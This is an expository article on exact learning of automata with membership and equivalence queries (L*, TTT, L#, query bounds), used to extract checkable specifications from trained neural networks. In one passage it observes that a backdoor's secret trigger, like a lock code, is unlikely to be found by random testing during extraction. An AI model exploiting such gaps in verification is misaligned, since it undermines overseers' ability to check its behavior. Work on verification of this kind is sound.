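# Extracting checkable specifications from neural networks by exact learning with queries

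## Queries, automata and what counts as a specification of a network

Exact learning is a part of computational learning theory in which an algorithm reconstructs an unknown rule by asking questions about it. The algorithm can ask how the rule classifies a particular input, and can propose a complete hypothesis and ask whether it is right. The theorists who developed these algorithms in the 1980s mostly imagined a human expert answering. A trained neural network can take the expert's place, and the algorithm then returns a formal model of the network's behavior, such as an automaton or a set of logical rules. A program can search this model for faults far more easily than it can search the network.

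### A gatekeeper and its automaton

A small network that controls a gate is a simple example of a neural policy, meaning a trained network that maps a history of inputs to a decision. It reads a history of events one symbol at a time, where 0 is a request without confirmation and 1 is a confirmation, and accepts or rejects the history so far. Its designers want it to allow one or two unconfirmed requests in a row, but to reject permanently after three. It should therefore accept 0010 and reject 0100011, where the final confirmations come after three unconfirmed requests in a row.

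A machine with four states carries out the intended rule. The states are Clear, One, Two and Locked, and the machine starts in Clear. A 0 moves it from Clear to One, from One to Two, and from Two to Locked. A 1 sends it to Clear from any state except Locked, which it never leaves. The machine accepts in every state except Locked.

An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols, here {0, 1}. A word is a finite sequence of symbols, including the empty word ε. A language is a set of words; the gatekeeper's language is the set of words that do not contain 000. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a set F of accepting states and a transition function δ. The transition function gives the next state for each state and symbol, as in δ(Two, 0) = Locked. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

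Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, described a finite automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. A user types in symbols and presses a button to end the question, and a light then shows yes or no. A network that classifies sequences also fits this description. The gatekeeper's language is an old benchmark for extraction, the fourth of seven small languages known as the Tomita grammars. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a recurrent network on each of the seven. A recurrent network reads a sequence symbol by symbol and updates a vector of numbers as it goes. Their method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

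Many networks need more outputs than yes and no. A Moore machine attaches an output from any finite set to each state, so a Moore version of the gatekeeper might show green in Clear, amber in One and Two, and red in Locked. A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs. A Mealy machine, as defined in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025), attaches an output to each transition, so it turns each input word into an output word of the same length. The two kinds of machine have the same power, apart from the output a Moore machine gives before reading any input, and researchers switch between them for convenience. The experiments in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) recovered Mealy machines for Moore targets because the software library supported Mealy machines better.

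### When two histories are the same state

An engineer could build the same gatekeeper with forty states, most of them redundant. The minimum is four, by a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Under the theorem, two histories lead to the same state if the gatekeeper would give the same answer for both, whatever input follows.

A distinguishing extension of two words x and y is a word z such that exactly one of xz and yz belongs to the language. The gate is open after both 0 and 00, but appending another 0 distinguishes them, because 00 is in the language and 000 is not. Any DFA for this language must therefore reach different states on 0 and 00, since from a shared state the extra 0 would give the same result for both. The words 00 and 0100 have no distinguishing extension, because as long as the gate is open, only the run of 0s at the end matters. The words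 ε, 0, 00 and 000 are all distinguishable from one another, and every other word is indistinguishable from one of them.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem says that a language is regular exactly when the number of such classes is finite, and that the smallest DFA has one state per class. Malkin (2024), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, proves the second half by using the classes as states. The machine starts in the class of ε, moves from the class of x to the class of xa on reading the symbol a, and accepts in the classes whose words belong to the language. This works because indistinguishable words stay indistinguishable when the same symbol follows both.

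The theorem helps with learning because it defines a state entirely through outward behavior. Given one history from each class and enough continuations to separate the classes, a learner can work out the whole automaton by asking for verdicts. The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, does essentially this.

The theorem also identifies rules that no DFA can capture. Suppose the designers had wanted a gate that opens only when confirmations and requests are equal in number. Then 0, 00, 000 and so on all fall into different classes, because only k confirmations balance k requests. This gives infinitely many classes, so no DFA can represent the gate. Even when the number of classes is finite, the DFA can be too large for anyone to read. Malkin shows that the language of words whose n-th symbol from the end is a 1 needs 2ⁿ states. A gate that checks whether the twentieth-to-last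 event was a confirmation therefore has a one-line rule in English, but its smallest DFA has just over a million states.

### Specifications that describe and specifications that prescribe

A specification is a finite formal description of behavior that a program can check. A normative specification states what a network should do. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives a typical example: the network may accept an input only if every key from a set K is immediately followed by a value from a set V. As it stands, the four-state gatekeeper is also normative, because it came from the designers and was not derived from the trained network.

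Exact learning produces descriptive specifications, which state what the network does. Suppose that training went slightly wrong and the real gatekeeper opens again if eleven confirmations follow the 000. A faithful extraction must then include states that count to eleven. Nothing in the extracted automaton marks those states as a mistake, so someone has to compare it with the intended automaton to identify them as one.

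To be checkable, a description must be finite and unambiguous, and there must be algorithms that decide questions about it. "The gate is wary of repeated requests" is finite but ambiguous. The network's weights meet the first two requirements, since they are a finite list of numbers that determines the verdict on every word, but they fall short on the third.

For automata, the algorithms exist and take little computation. Rabin and Scott proved that if a DFA with r states accepts any word, it accepts one shorter than r, because an accepted word of length r or more must pass through some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter accepted word. They also proved that if two automata with m and n states differ on any word, they differ on one shorter than m × n. For example, if the gatekeeper differs from a laxer, five-state version that locks after four 0s, the two must differ on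 some word of fewer than 20 symbols. A program that runs both machines side by side has at most 20 pairs of states to visit, and after three steps it finds that they differ on 000.

The corresponding questions about a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are much harder. Sälzer and colleagues asked whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one word. No algorithm can decide this for the idealized encoders that theorists usually study. With fixed-width arithmetic, as on real hardware, the question is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so it is impractical to solve in the worst case. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that for fixed-precision transformers, this question and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same words) are both complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable in exponential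 memory. They also found transformers whose smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger.

These are worst-case results, and the last one uses transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues built specifically to count up to doubly exponential numbers. A trained gatekeeper could still have a four-state description, which makes extraction worth trying. An analyst examines the extracted model as a surrogate for the network, and the conclusions apply to the network as far as the two agree.

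### Membership and equivalence queries

Angluin (1988) defined the queries precisely in *Queries and Concept Learning*. Here L* denotes the unknown language, not the algorithm of the same name. A membership query asks whether a given word belongs to L*. An equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis L equals L*. If it does not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a word that belongs to exactly one of the two languages. Angluin (1987) called a teacher who answers both kinds of query "minimally adequate".

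Suppose a learner guesses that the gatekeeper rejects every word containing 00. The teacher might answer no and return 00, 1001 or a much longer word as a counterexample. Angluin assumes the choice is arbitrary, so a learning method has to succeed whichever counterexample it gets.

Membership queries alone cannot identify the language a network accepts, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite list of answers. A tester could ask about all words of up to 30 symbols, about two billion of them, and find no mistakes in the gatekeeper's answers. A gatekeeper whose only mistake is to accept one 31-symbol word beginning with 000 would have given the same answers.

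### Exact, probably approximately correct, and tested

Given truthful answers to both kinds of query, a learner can aim for exact identification, which means halting with a hypothesis that agrees with the target on every word. This definition involves no margin of error and no distribution of inputs.

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, a criterion Angluin takes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, is weaker. It assumes a probability distribution D over words and two small numbers, ε (here not the empty word), which bounds the error, and δ, which bounds the probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must disagree with the target on at most a fraction ε of the words drawn from D. Angluin showed that a learner can achieve this by replacing each equivalence query with a batch of random tests.

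How useful such a guarantee is depends on D. If D generates words of 100 symbols by flipping a fair coin for each symbol, only about 0.026 percent of the words avoid three 0s in a row. A one-state automaton that rejects everything therefore agrees with the gatekeeper on more than 99.97 percent of these words. It easily meets the standard for ε = 0.001, even though it rejects every word the gatekeeper accepts.

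Test-set accuracy compares the network with its intended labels and involves no extracted model. Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network to recognize simple email addresses, and it scored 100 percent on 40,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples. If the test samples are independent draws, the perfect test score implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the network errs on less than about 0.15 percent of inputs from the test distribution. In under half a minute, extraction found 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, which the network accepts although none of them is an email address. The error bound does not apply to inputs chosen by someone trying to get past a filter, because those inputs are not drawn from the test distribution.

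The same run shows that a counterexample can come from an error in either the network or the learner's hypothesis. Of the seven counterexamples found, three exposed errors in the network. In the other four, such as @@y.net, the network classified the word correctly and the learner's current hypothesis was wrong.

### Why a network cannot confirm a hypothesis

A network can fill half of the teacher's role very well, because it can easily answer membership queries. The learner runs the network once on the word and reads whether it accepts, without needing access to the internal activations. Fica and Otop note that engineers who learn models of smartcards and network protocols also answer these queries by running the existing system.

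An equivalence query is harder to answer, because a yes covers infinitely many words and each run of the network tests only one. Knowing the network's parameters does not solve this in general. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks assign the same weight to every word. Given any computer program, one can construct a network that simulates it and matches a certain trivial network unless the program halts. An algorithm for deciding equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extends the result to the comparison that extraction needs, between a recurrent network and a weighted or probabilistic automaton.

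Those proofs rely on numbers of unlimited precision, which real networks don't have. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. On real hardware, then, Rabin and Scott's procedure would eventually answer the question. The network that Weiss and colleagues trained on the gatekeeper language had two layers of 100 numbers each. At 32 bits per number, that allows 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ states, and the procedure would have to rule out differences on words of up to roughly 2⁶⁴⁰² symbols. The automaton they extracted has four states, but we can't assume that four are enough, because the equivalence query was supposed to establish that.

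In practice, then, a substitute has to answer the equivalence queries. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* uses random walks to look for disagreements between the hypothesis and the target. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) warns that such statistical checks may require heavy testing for high accuracy. Any substitute can avoid wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample. It may still accept a wrong hypothesis if the search stops too early.

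## How the L* algorithm builds an automaton from answers

Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced L*, which finds the Myhill–Nerode classes of an unknown language one after another and builds an automaton from them. Most later algorithms for the task are variations on L*. Suppose for now that a teacher answers both kinds of query truthfully.

### The observation table

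L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to an access word, a history that leads to some state of the target. Each column belongs to a test suffix, a continuation that may separate two histories. The cell for access word s and suffix e is 1 if the target accepts the combined word se and 0 if it rejects it. Filling a cell takes one membership query, unless another cell already holds the answer for the same word. The row for s records how the target behaves after s on the suffixes tried so far.

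The upper part of the table holds the set S of access words, which will supply the states. The lower part holds their one-symbol extensions, which will supply the transitions. Both S and the set E of suffixes initially contain only the empty word ε.

The learner can read an automaton off the table once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If a lower row doesn't occur in the upper part, some transition leads to a state the learner doesn't have yet, so the learner moves that row's word into S and adds the word's extensions to the lower part.

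The table is consistent if, whenever two access words s and t have the same row, sa and ta also have the same row for every symbol a. If sa and ta differ in some column e, then the suffix ae separates s from t, and the learner adds ae as a new column.

Each distinct upper row then becomes a state of the hypothesis. The row of ε is the starting state, and a state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column ε. Reading the symbol a moves the automaton from the row of s to the row of sa. Closedness guarantees that the row of sa is also a state, and consistency guarantees that the move does not depend on which access word represents the current state.

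### The gatekeeper, query by query

The gatekeeper should reject every word containing 000. The learner first asks about ε, 0 and 1. The target accepts all three, so every row is a single 1 and the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has one accepting state that loops back to itself on both symbols, so it accepts every word. The teacher answers no and returns the counterexample 000.

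Algorithms differ in what they do with a counterexample. One simple method adds all of its proper suffixes as columns, which is slightly fewer columns than Maler and Pnueli proposed. For 000 these suffixes are ε, 0 and 00, and ε is already a column. A column for 000 itself would be useless, because the target rejects every word that ends in 000.

With three columns, the rows of ε and 1 are both 111. The row of 0 is 110, because 0 followed by 00 gives the rejected word 000. No access word has that row, so the learner moves 0 into S and adds 00 and 01 to the lower part of the table. The row of 00 is 100, which is also new, so the learner moves 00 into S. The word 000 then has the row 000, which is new too, so the learner moves it into S. Its extensions have the same row, so the table is now closed.

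| Part | Word | ε | 0 | 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clear |
| Upper | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | One |
| Upper | 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Two |
| Upper | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| Lower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clear |
| Lower | 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clear |
| Lower | 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clear |
| Lower | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| Lower | 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Locked |

The table has 9 prefixes and 3 suffixes, so it has 27 cells, but only 19 distinct words, because different pairs of prefix and suffix can form the same word. The word 000, for instance, is both 0 followed by 00 and 00 followed by 0. The four upper rows are the four states of the designers' machine, and the lower rows complete the transitions. For example, 001 has the same row as ε, so a confirmation in Two leads back to Clear. Similarly, 0001 has the same row as 000, so a confirmation in Locked changes nothing. The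 teacher accepts this second hypothesis.

Angluin's original version reaches the same table differently. It adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, so the access words are ε, 0, 00 and 000, and the only column is ε. The first three words share the row 1, but appending 0 to ε gives an accepted word and appending 0 to 00 gives a rejected one. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds the column 0. The words ε and 0 still share the row 11, but their extensions 0 and 00 have the rows 11 and 10, so the learner adds the column 00.

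The version that adds suffixes never has to restore consistency, because it adds a word to S only if the word's row is new. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, call a table sharp if no two of its access words have the same row.

### Why every state is real and the loop ends

The rows of One and Two differ in the column 0, so no automaton for this language can be in the same state after the histories 0 and 00. One can check that a network distinguishes them by running it on 00 and 000. The same holds for any two states of any hypothesis, because their rows differ at some suffix and the table records both verdicts. A hypothesis therefore never has more states than the minimal automaton.

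Equal rows are weaker evidence, because they show only that no suffix tried so far separates the two words, as with ε and 0 in the first table. So when L* builds a wrong automaton, it has merged words that lead to different states in the target.

To see why the loop ends, we can take any counterexample w, a word on which the target and the hypothesis disagree, and replace longer and longer prefixes of it with the access word of the state that the hypothesis reaches on that prefix. After the last replacement, only an access word is left, and the target and the hypothesis agree on it. The hypothesis gives this access word the same verdict as w because both lead it to the same state. The target therefore gives w and the access word different verdicts, so its verdict must change at some replacement.

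Suppose the change happens when the replaced prefix grows by the symbol a, leaving the suffix v. Let s be the access word before this step and t the one after it. The hypothesis moves from s to t on a because sa and t have equal rows, but the target classifies sav and tv differently. Adding v as a column therefore makes the two rows unequal. The row of sa cannot match that of any other access word either, because those rows already differed from t's, and so from sa's, in an older column. The table is no longer closed, so the learner has to add a state.

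Each counterexample thus adds at least one state, and the number of states can never exceed n, the number of Myhill–Nerode classes, so the learner can propose at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses. For the gatekeeper the limit is three, and the run above produced only one wrong hypothesis. If there are infinitely many classes, as with the gate that balances confirmations against requests, there is no limit, and L* produces larger and larger automata for as long as the teacher finds counterexamples.

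### Finding the one suffix that matters

The argument above uses only one suffix v, so most of the columns a long counterexample would add are unnecessary. *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1993) finds v by binary search.

Suppose the teacher had answered the first gatekeeper hypothesis with 0100011. The hypothesis has only the access word ε, so replacing a prefix means deleting it. The target rejects the whole word but accepts ε, which is left when all seven symbols are deleted. The learner deletes the first three symbols and asks about 0011. The target accepts it, so the answer must change from reject to accept within the first three deletions. The learner next tries deleting only the first symbol, then the first two, and the target rejects both 100011 and 00011. Deleting the third symbol therefore changes the answer, so v is 0011. The search took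 three queries. Each query halves the range, so a counterexample of 1,000 symbols would take about ten.

This saving can produce a hypothesis that contradicts the table. With the columns ε and 0011, the learner finds two states, both accepting, so the new hypothesis still accepts every word, even though the table already records that the target rejects 00011. This can happen because the set of suffixes contains 0011 but not 011, 11 or 1. The learner can use 00011 as a new counterexample without asking the teacher for one. A second binary search yields the suffix 011, and the table then has four distinct rows.

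### Trees in place of the table

Many cells in a table don't help distinguish states. Once the target has rejected 0001, that history must lead to Locked, the only rejecting state. The learner still needs verdicts on 00010 and 000100 to fill in the table.

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani avoided such queries in their 1994 textbook by using a classification tree, or discrimination tree. Each inner node holds a suffix, and each leaf holds a state. Starting at the root, the learner classifies a word by appending each node's suffix to it, asking for the verdict and following the matching branch until it reaches a leaf. For the gatekeeper, the root tests ε and sends rejected words to Locked. The next node tests 0 and sends rejected words to Two, and the last tests 00 to separate One from Clear. The finished tree classifies all nine prefixes with 20 tests, compared with the table's 27 cells.

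The tree makes it hard to run the queries for one word in parallel, because the learner cannot choose its next query until it has the previous answer. Neural networks process large batches efficiently, so on a network the tree may reduce running time less than it reduces the number of queries.

Long counterexamples cause a different kind of waste by making later queries longer than necessary. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014), in *The TTT Algorithm*, give the example of a file that a program can write to only after changing its access mode. A log of normal use might contain 15 commands, mostly repetitions of open, read and close, before a write exposes an error in the hypothesis. Only the change of mode, an open and the write matter. But Rivest and Schapire's method stores everything after the change of mode as a suffix, and Kearns and Vazirani's stores everything before the write as an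 access word, so later queries repeat the useless commands.

TTT treats a suffix from a counterexample as temporary and later replaces it with a shorter one, which it builds by adding a single symbol to the front of a suffix it has already made permanent. In the gatekeeper run with the longer counterexample, TTT would replace 0011 and 011 with 0 and 00. TTT is named after its three tree-shaped data structures, which together need only memory proportional to the size of the hypothesis.

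Isberner and colleagues measured the effect by learning three models of concurrent systems, with 50, 97 and 664 states, from counterexamples of up to 3,000 symbols. Algorithms that store nearly all prefixes or suffixes of a counterexample, including the original L*, ran out of memory on long ones. TTT needed the fewest membership queries on all three systems. On the largest, with counterexamples of 2,000 symbols, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm sent 670 times as many symbols as TTT, and Rivest and Schapire's up to 1,100 times as many. But on the smallest system, which had few loops and so little redundancy to remove, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm sent fewer symbols than TTT once counterexamples reached 800 symbols.

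*LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025), a paper on a widely used software library for automata learning, presents two algorithms, Lλ and TTTλ, which apply TTT's method of removing redundancy to L* and to TTT itself.

### L# and apartness

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that stores all answers in an observation tree instead of a table or classification tree. The tree's nodes are the words the learner has asked about and their prefixes. Two nodes are apart if the tree already holds different verdicts for them after the same continuation, which is called a witness. New answers can make more nodes apart but can never undo apartness. If two nodes are not apart, the learner may lack the evidence to distinguish them.

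A few answers can establish a lot in this way. After the gatekeeper's first hypothesis fails on 000, L# asks only about 00 to analyze the counterexample, and the target accepts it. The verdicts on ε, 0, 00 and 000 now prove that there are four states:

- 000 is apart from the other three because it is the only rejected word.
- 00 is apart from both ε and 0, with the witness 0, because the target rejects 000 but accepts 0 and 00.
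- 0 is apart from ε, with the witness 00, because the target rejects 000 but accepts 00.

Nodes that are all apart from one another form the basis, and their immediate successors outside it form the frontier. L# applies four rules. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it joins the basis. If a basis node lacks a successor for some symbol, L# queries that extension. If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, L# appends the witness that separates those two and queries the result. The answer rules out at least one of the two. Once every basis node has all its successors and no frontier node is apart from the whole basis, L# can propose a hypothesis.

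For the gatekeeper, this procedure can finish after 12 distinct words, compared with 19 for the table. It does so if L# picks the witness 00 to place the frontier nodes 1, 01 and 001, because one accepted word, such as 100, then rules out both One and Two.

Vaandrager and colleagues also built a variant in which each input can depend on the outputs so far, so that one run can separate several candidate states. They tested both versions on models of bank cards and of the SSH, TCP and TLS protocols, with up to 66 states. Plain L# did no better than TTT in the learning phase, but the adaptive variant was among the fastest algorithms on every model. When they also counted the tests that stood in for equivalence queries, all the algorithms performed about equally, because those tests made up most of the total. The same is likely to be true for neural networks, where equivalence queries are also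 the hard part. L# saves queries but uses a lot of memory, and the prototype failed on a benchmark with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, which would have required a tree of about 25 million nodes.

*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) extends L# to a teacher that may also answer "don't care". Someone analyzing a network could give this answer for malformed inputs, where the network's behavior is irrelevant. The learner then looks for the smallest automaton that fits the remaining answers. Finding it is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a constraint solver for that step. On one set of industrial benchmarks, the algorithm ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier one, even though the earlier one did not guarantee the smallest automaton.

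### More than two outputs

Closedness and consistency only require the learner to compare rows for equality, so the cells can hold any kind of output. For a Moore machine, a cell holds the output of the state that the word reaches. In the colored-light version of the gatekeeper, ε gives green and 0 gives amber, so the learner finds a second state before seeing any counterexample. Its first hypothesis wrongly predicts amber for 000. Rivest and Schapire's search then returns the suffix 0, and two columns are enough to separate all four states: green–amber, amber–amber, amber–red and red–red. The table has 18 cells instead of 27 because each answer carries more information.

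A Mealy machine produces its outputs on transitions, so the empty suffix gives no output and the learner starts with the single symbols as columns. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper, defines each cell of the table as the system's output for the access word followed by the suffix. The cell for access word s and symbol a therefore also gives the output on the transition from the state of s on a. L# was designed for Mealy machines, and its membership queries return the whole sequence of outputs. A recurrent network that gives a verdict after every symbol can answer in the same way, so a single run on the word 100 also provides the verdicts on 1 and 10.

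### A machine-checked L*

For almost forty years, the only correctness proofs for L* were done by hand, separately from the programs that people ran. In November 2026, Mascherbauer and Aichernig published the first machine-checked proof in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*. Lean is a programming language in which a programmer can also state and prove theorems about a program. The theorems therefore apply to the executable learner, and if a change to the code made one of them false, Lean would reject its proof.

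The theorems separate two requirements on the teacher that are usually combined. A teacher is sound if every counterexample it returns is genuine, and complete if it confirms only correct hypotheses. For any sound teacher whose language is regular, Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove that L* terminates and that the result has no more states than the minimal automaton for that language. If the teacher is also complete, the result is the minimal automaton, up to the names of the states. Completeness matters only for hypotheses no larger than the minimal automaton, because L* never proposes a larger one.

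The guarantees that do not assume completeness are more useful for network extraction, because random testing is sound but not complete. If the tests miss an error, the theorems still imply that the wrong automaton has too few states. The user must separately prove that the network's language is regular, since Lean cannot infer this from an arbitrary yes-or-no function.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig give an example in which the teacher tries 500 random words of ten symbols for each equivalence query. The target language contains all words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The learner received the counterexamples bb and bab and returned the correct four-state automaton. No theorem guaranteed this result, but they could confirm it afterwards because they already had a four-state automaton for the language, and any four-state automaton the learner returns must match it. With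 a trained network, the number of states is usually unknown.

The formalization also shows which features of the table the proof depends on. If S contains a word but not all of its prefixes, L* can create a state that its hypothesis never reaches. For example, a table for the language that contains only ab, with the access words ε and ab and the single column ε, is closed and consistent, but its hypothesis stays in the starting state and rejects ab. The set of suffixes must likewise contain every suffix of its members, or the hypothesis can contradict the table, as it did after Rivest and Schapire's search. The proof covers only Angluin's original treatment of counterexamples and leaves Rivest and Schapire's method and L# to future work. Thorsten Wißmann has separately proved query bounds for L# in Agda, another proof assistant.

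About three quarters of the 2,400 lines of code are proofs. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, wrote some of them, including the final theorems on correctness and minimality. Lean checks these the same way as the ones people wrote, but a human reviewer still has to make sure that the theorems state the intended properties.

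## How many queries exact learning needs

L* needed 19 membership queries and two equivalence queries to learn the four-state gatekeeper. In general, the number of queries depends on the number of symbols in the alphabet (k), the number of states in the minimal automaton (n) and the length of the longest counterexample (m). The most efficient algorithms, including TTT and L#, need O(kn² + n log m) membership queries and at most n equivalence queries, the last of which confirms that the learned automaton is correct.

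### Where the two terms come from

The term kn² comes from the size of the observation table. The learner ends up with n access words, each with k one-symbol extensions, so the table has at most kn + 1 rows. It starts with one column and, with Rivest and Schapire's binary search, gains one per counterexample. There are at most n − 1 counterexamples, so the table has at most n columns. For the gatekeeper, that is at most 9 rows and 4 columns, or 36 cells. Counting transitions also gives kn², because the automaton has kn transitions, each could lead to any of n states, and a query may rule out only one of those states.

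The term n log m counts the queries used by the binary searches, about log₂ m per counterexample. Angluin's original version adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table, so m multiplies the first term instead. With 3 symbols, 10 states and counterexamples of 1,000 symbols, the original table could grow to about 360,000 cells. With binary search, kn² is 300 and the searches add about 100 queries.

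Now suppose the alphabet has 100,000 symbols, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, and the automaton has 1,000 states. Then kn² is 10¹¹. A network that answered 10,000 queries a second would need almost four months to answer that many. The binary searches add only about 10,000 queries.

Counting queries understates the time spent on long words, because a network takes longer to read them. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, 2023) gives a corresponding bound of O(kmn² + mn log m) on the total number of symbols. Counterexamples ten times as long can increase this total about tenfold.

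### What no algorithm can avoid

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Kruger and colleagues construct a family of automata that differ only in where some of their transitions lead, and they let the learner know everything else in advance. Half of the states have k − 1 such transitions each, and each transition has n/2 possible destinations. In the worst case, a membership query rules out one destination of one transition, and a counterexample settles one transition completely. For even n, any algorithm must therefore satisfy

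membership queries + (n/2 − 1) × counterexamples ≥ (k − 1) × n/2 × (n/2 − 1).

With 100,000 symbols and 1,000 states, the right-hand side is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, and a thousand counterexamples would account for only half a million of that. So in the worst case, no algorithm could improve on kn² by more than a factor of about four. The bound is much weaker for small targets. With 3 symbols and 10 states, the right-hand side is 40, and nine counterexamples could account for 36 of that.

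The worst case shown for L# comes even closer to its upper bound. Kruger and colleagues show that if the alphabet has more symbols than the automaton has states, L# can need (k − 3)n(n − 1) membership queries, plus about log₂(m/n) more for each of n − 1 counterexamples. They left open whether another algorithm could avoid the dependence on m.

These worst cases are contrived, but learning an arbitrary automaton also takes many queries. As Fica and Otop point out, the answers must carry enough information to single out one of exponentially many minimal automata. An automaton with 100,000 symbols and 1,000 states has 10⁸ transitions. Specifying where each one leads takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so the total is about a billion. Learning can take far fewer queries only if the target has structure that the learner can exploit, such as when most symbols have the same effect.

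### Why the learner needs both kinds of query

A six-digit combination lock accepts exactly one word, its code. Its minimal automaton has only eight states, one for each number of correct digits so far (zero to six) and one for failure. But with membership queries alone, a learner can rule out only one code per query, so it may need 999,999 queries even if it knows the target is a six-digit lock.

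A single equivalence query reveals the code of a lock automaton, which accepts only one six-digit word. The learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the code. L* can then work out the eight states with fewer than 700 membership queries. When the target is a network, the substitute for the equivalence query has to find the code itself, and a random six-digit word has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A backdoor in a network, meaning a hidden response to a secret trigger, poses the same problem.

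Membership queries alone can be enough if the learner knows more about the target. Kruger and colleagues present a version of L# that assumes that, for any two states, some continuation of at most h symbols separates them. It tries every word of h + 1 symbols from each state it finds, which takes at most nkʰ⁺¹ membership queries and no equivalence queries. For the gatekeeper, h is 2 and the limit is 32 queries. More than two thirds of the 46 bank-card and protocol models from the L# tests have an h of 1 or 2. But for the lock, h is 6 and the limit is 80 million queries. An analyst also usually can't know h for a trained network.

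Equivalence queries alone fail for a different reason. The teacher may choose unhelpful counterexamples. Suppose every hypothesis must also be a lock. If the learner proposes the code 000000, the teacher can return 000000 as the counterexample, which eliminates only that code. Without that restriction on hypotheses, the learner can avoid the problem in this example by proposing an automaton that rejects everything.

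Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, found families of automata for which the teacher can answer any hypothesis of reasonable size with a counterexample that eliminates only a tiny fraction of the family. Angluin called this property "approximate fingerprints" and proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can use equivalence queries alone to identify a class that has it. DFAs have it, and the proof does not rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proved the converse, that polynomially many equivalence queries are enough to identify any class without approximate fingerprints.

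### Learning from examples alone

A learner that cannot ask questions has only the labeled words it is given, such as a log of a network's past decisions. One natural goal is to find the smallest DFA that agrees with all of them. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Finding a DFA whose size is within any fixed polynomial of the smallest is also NP-hard. The smallest DFA can be found in time polynomial in the size of the sample if the sample includes every word of up to n symbols, but the problem is hard again if even a small fixed fraction of those words is missing. Membership queries let the learner get the missing labels it needs.

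Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that a learner cannot get around these results by returning something other than a small DFA, because a successful learner could be used to break encryption. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt messages with the public key, so an attacker can produce any number of encrypted messages, each labeled with one bit of the original. A fairly small DFA with the secret key built in can compute that bit if the input word presents the encrypted message in a suitably repetitive form. A learner that could predict from random examples whether a DFA accepts a word, even slightly better than chance, could therefore extract information from encrypted messages without the secret key.

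This argument applies whether the learner returns a DFA, a neural network or any other efficient program. The barrier remains even if each example also lists the symbols that could come next.

### What membership queries rescue

DFAs become PAC learnable once the learner can ask membership queries, because, as Angluin showed, random tests can replace equivalence queries. In cryptographic terms, a membership query amounts to asking for the decryption of a message the attacker chooses, and the basic form of RSA is not secure against such attacks.

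Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, therefore used an encryption system that does withstand them. They showed that if at least one of three standard problems, such as factoring certain large numbers, is intractable, then no efficient learner can predict Boolean formulas, nondeterministic automata, or unions or intersections of several DFAs, even with membership queries.

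This doesn't contradict the efficiency of L*, which is measured relative to the size of the minimal DFA. An intersection of DFAs is a regular language, but its minimal DFA can have as many states as the product of their sizes. Ten rules with 20 states each can require 20¹⁰ states, or about 10¹³. A network that enforces ten such rules at once could therefore have a short description that no query learner can find efficiently.

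Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, if one-way functions exist, membership queries add no power to PAC learning of formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are ORs of ANDs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

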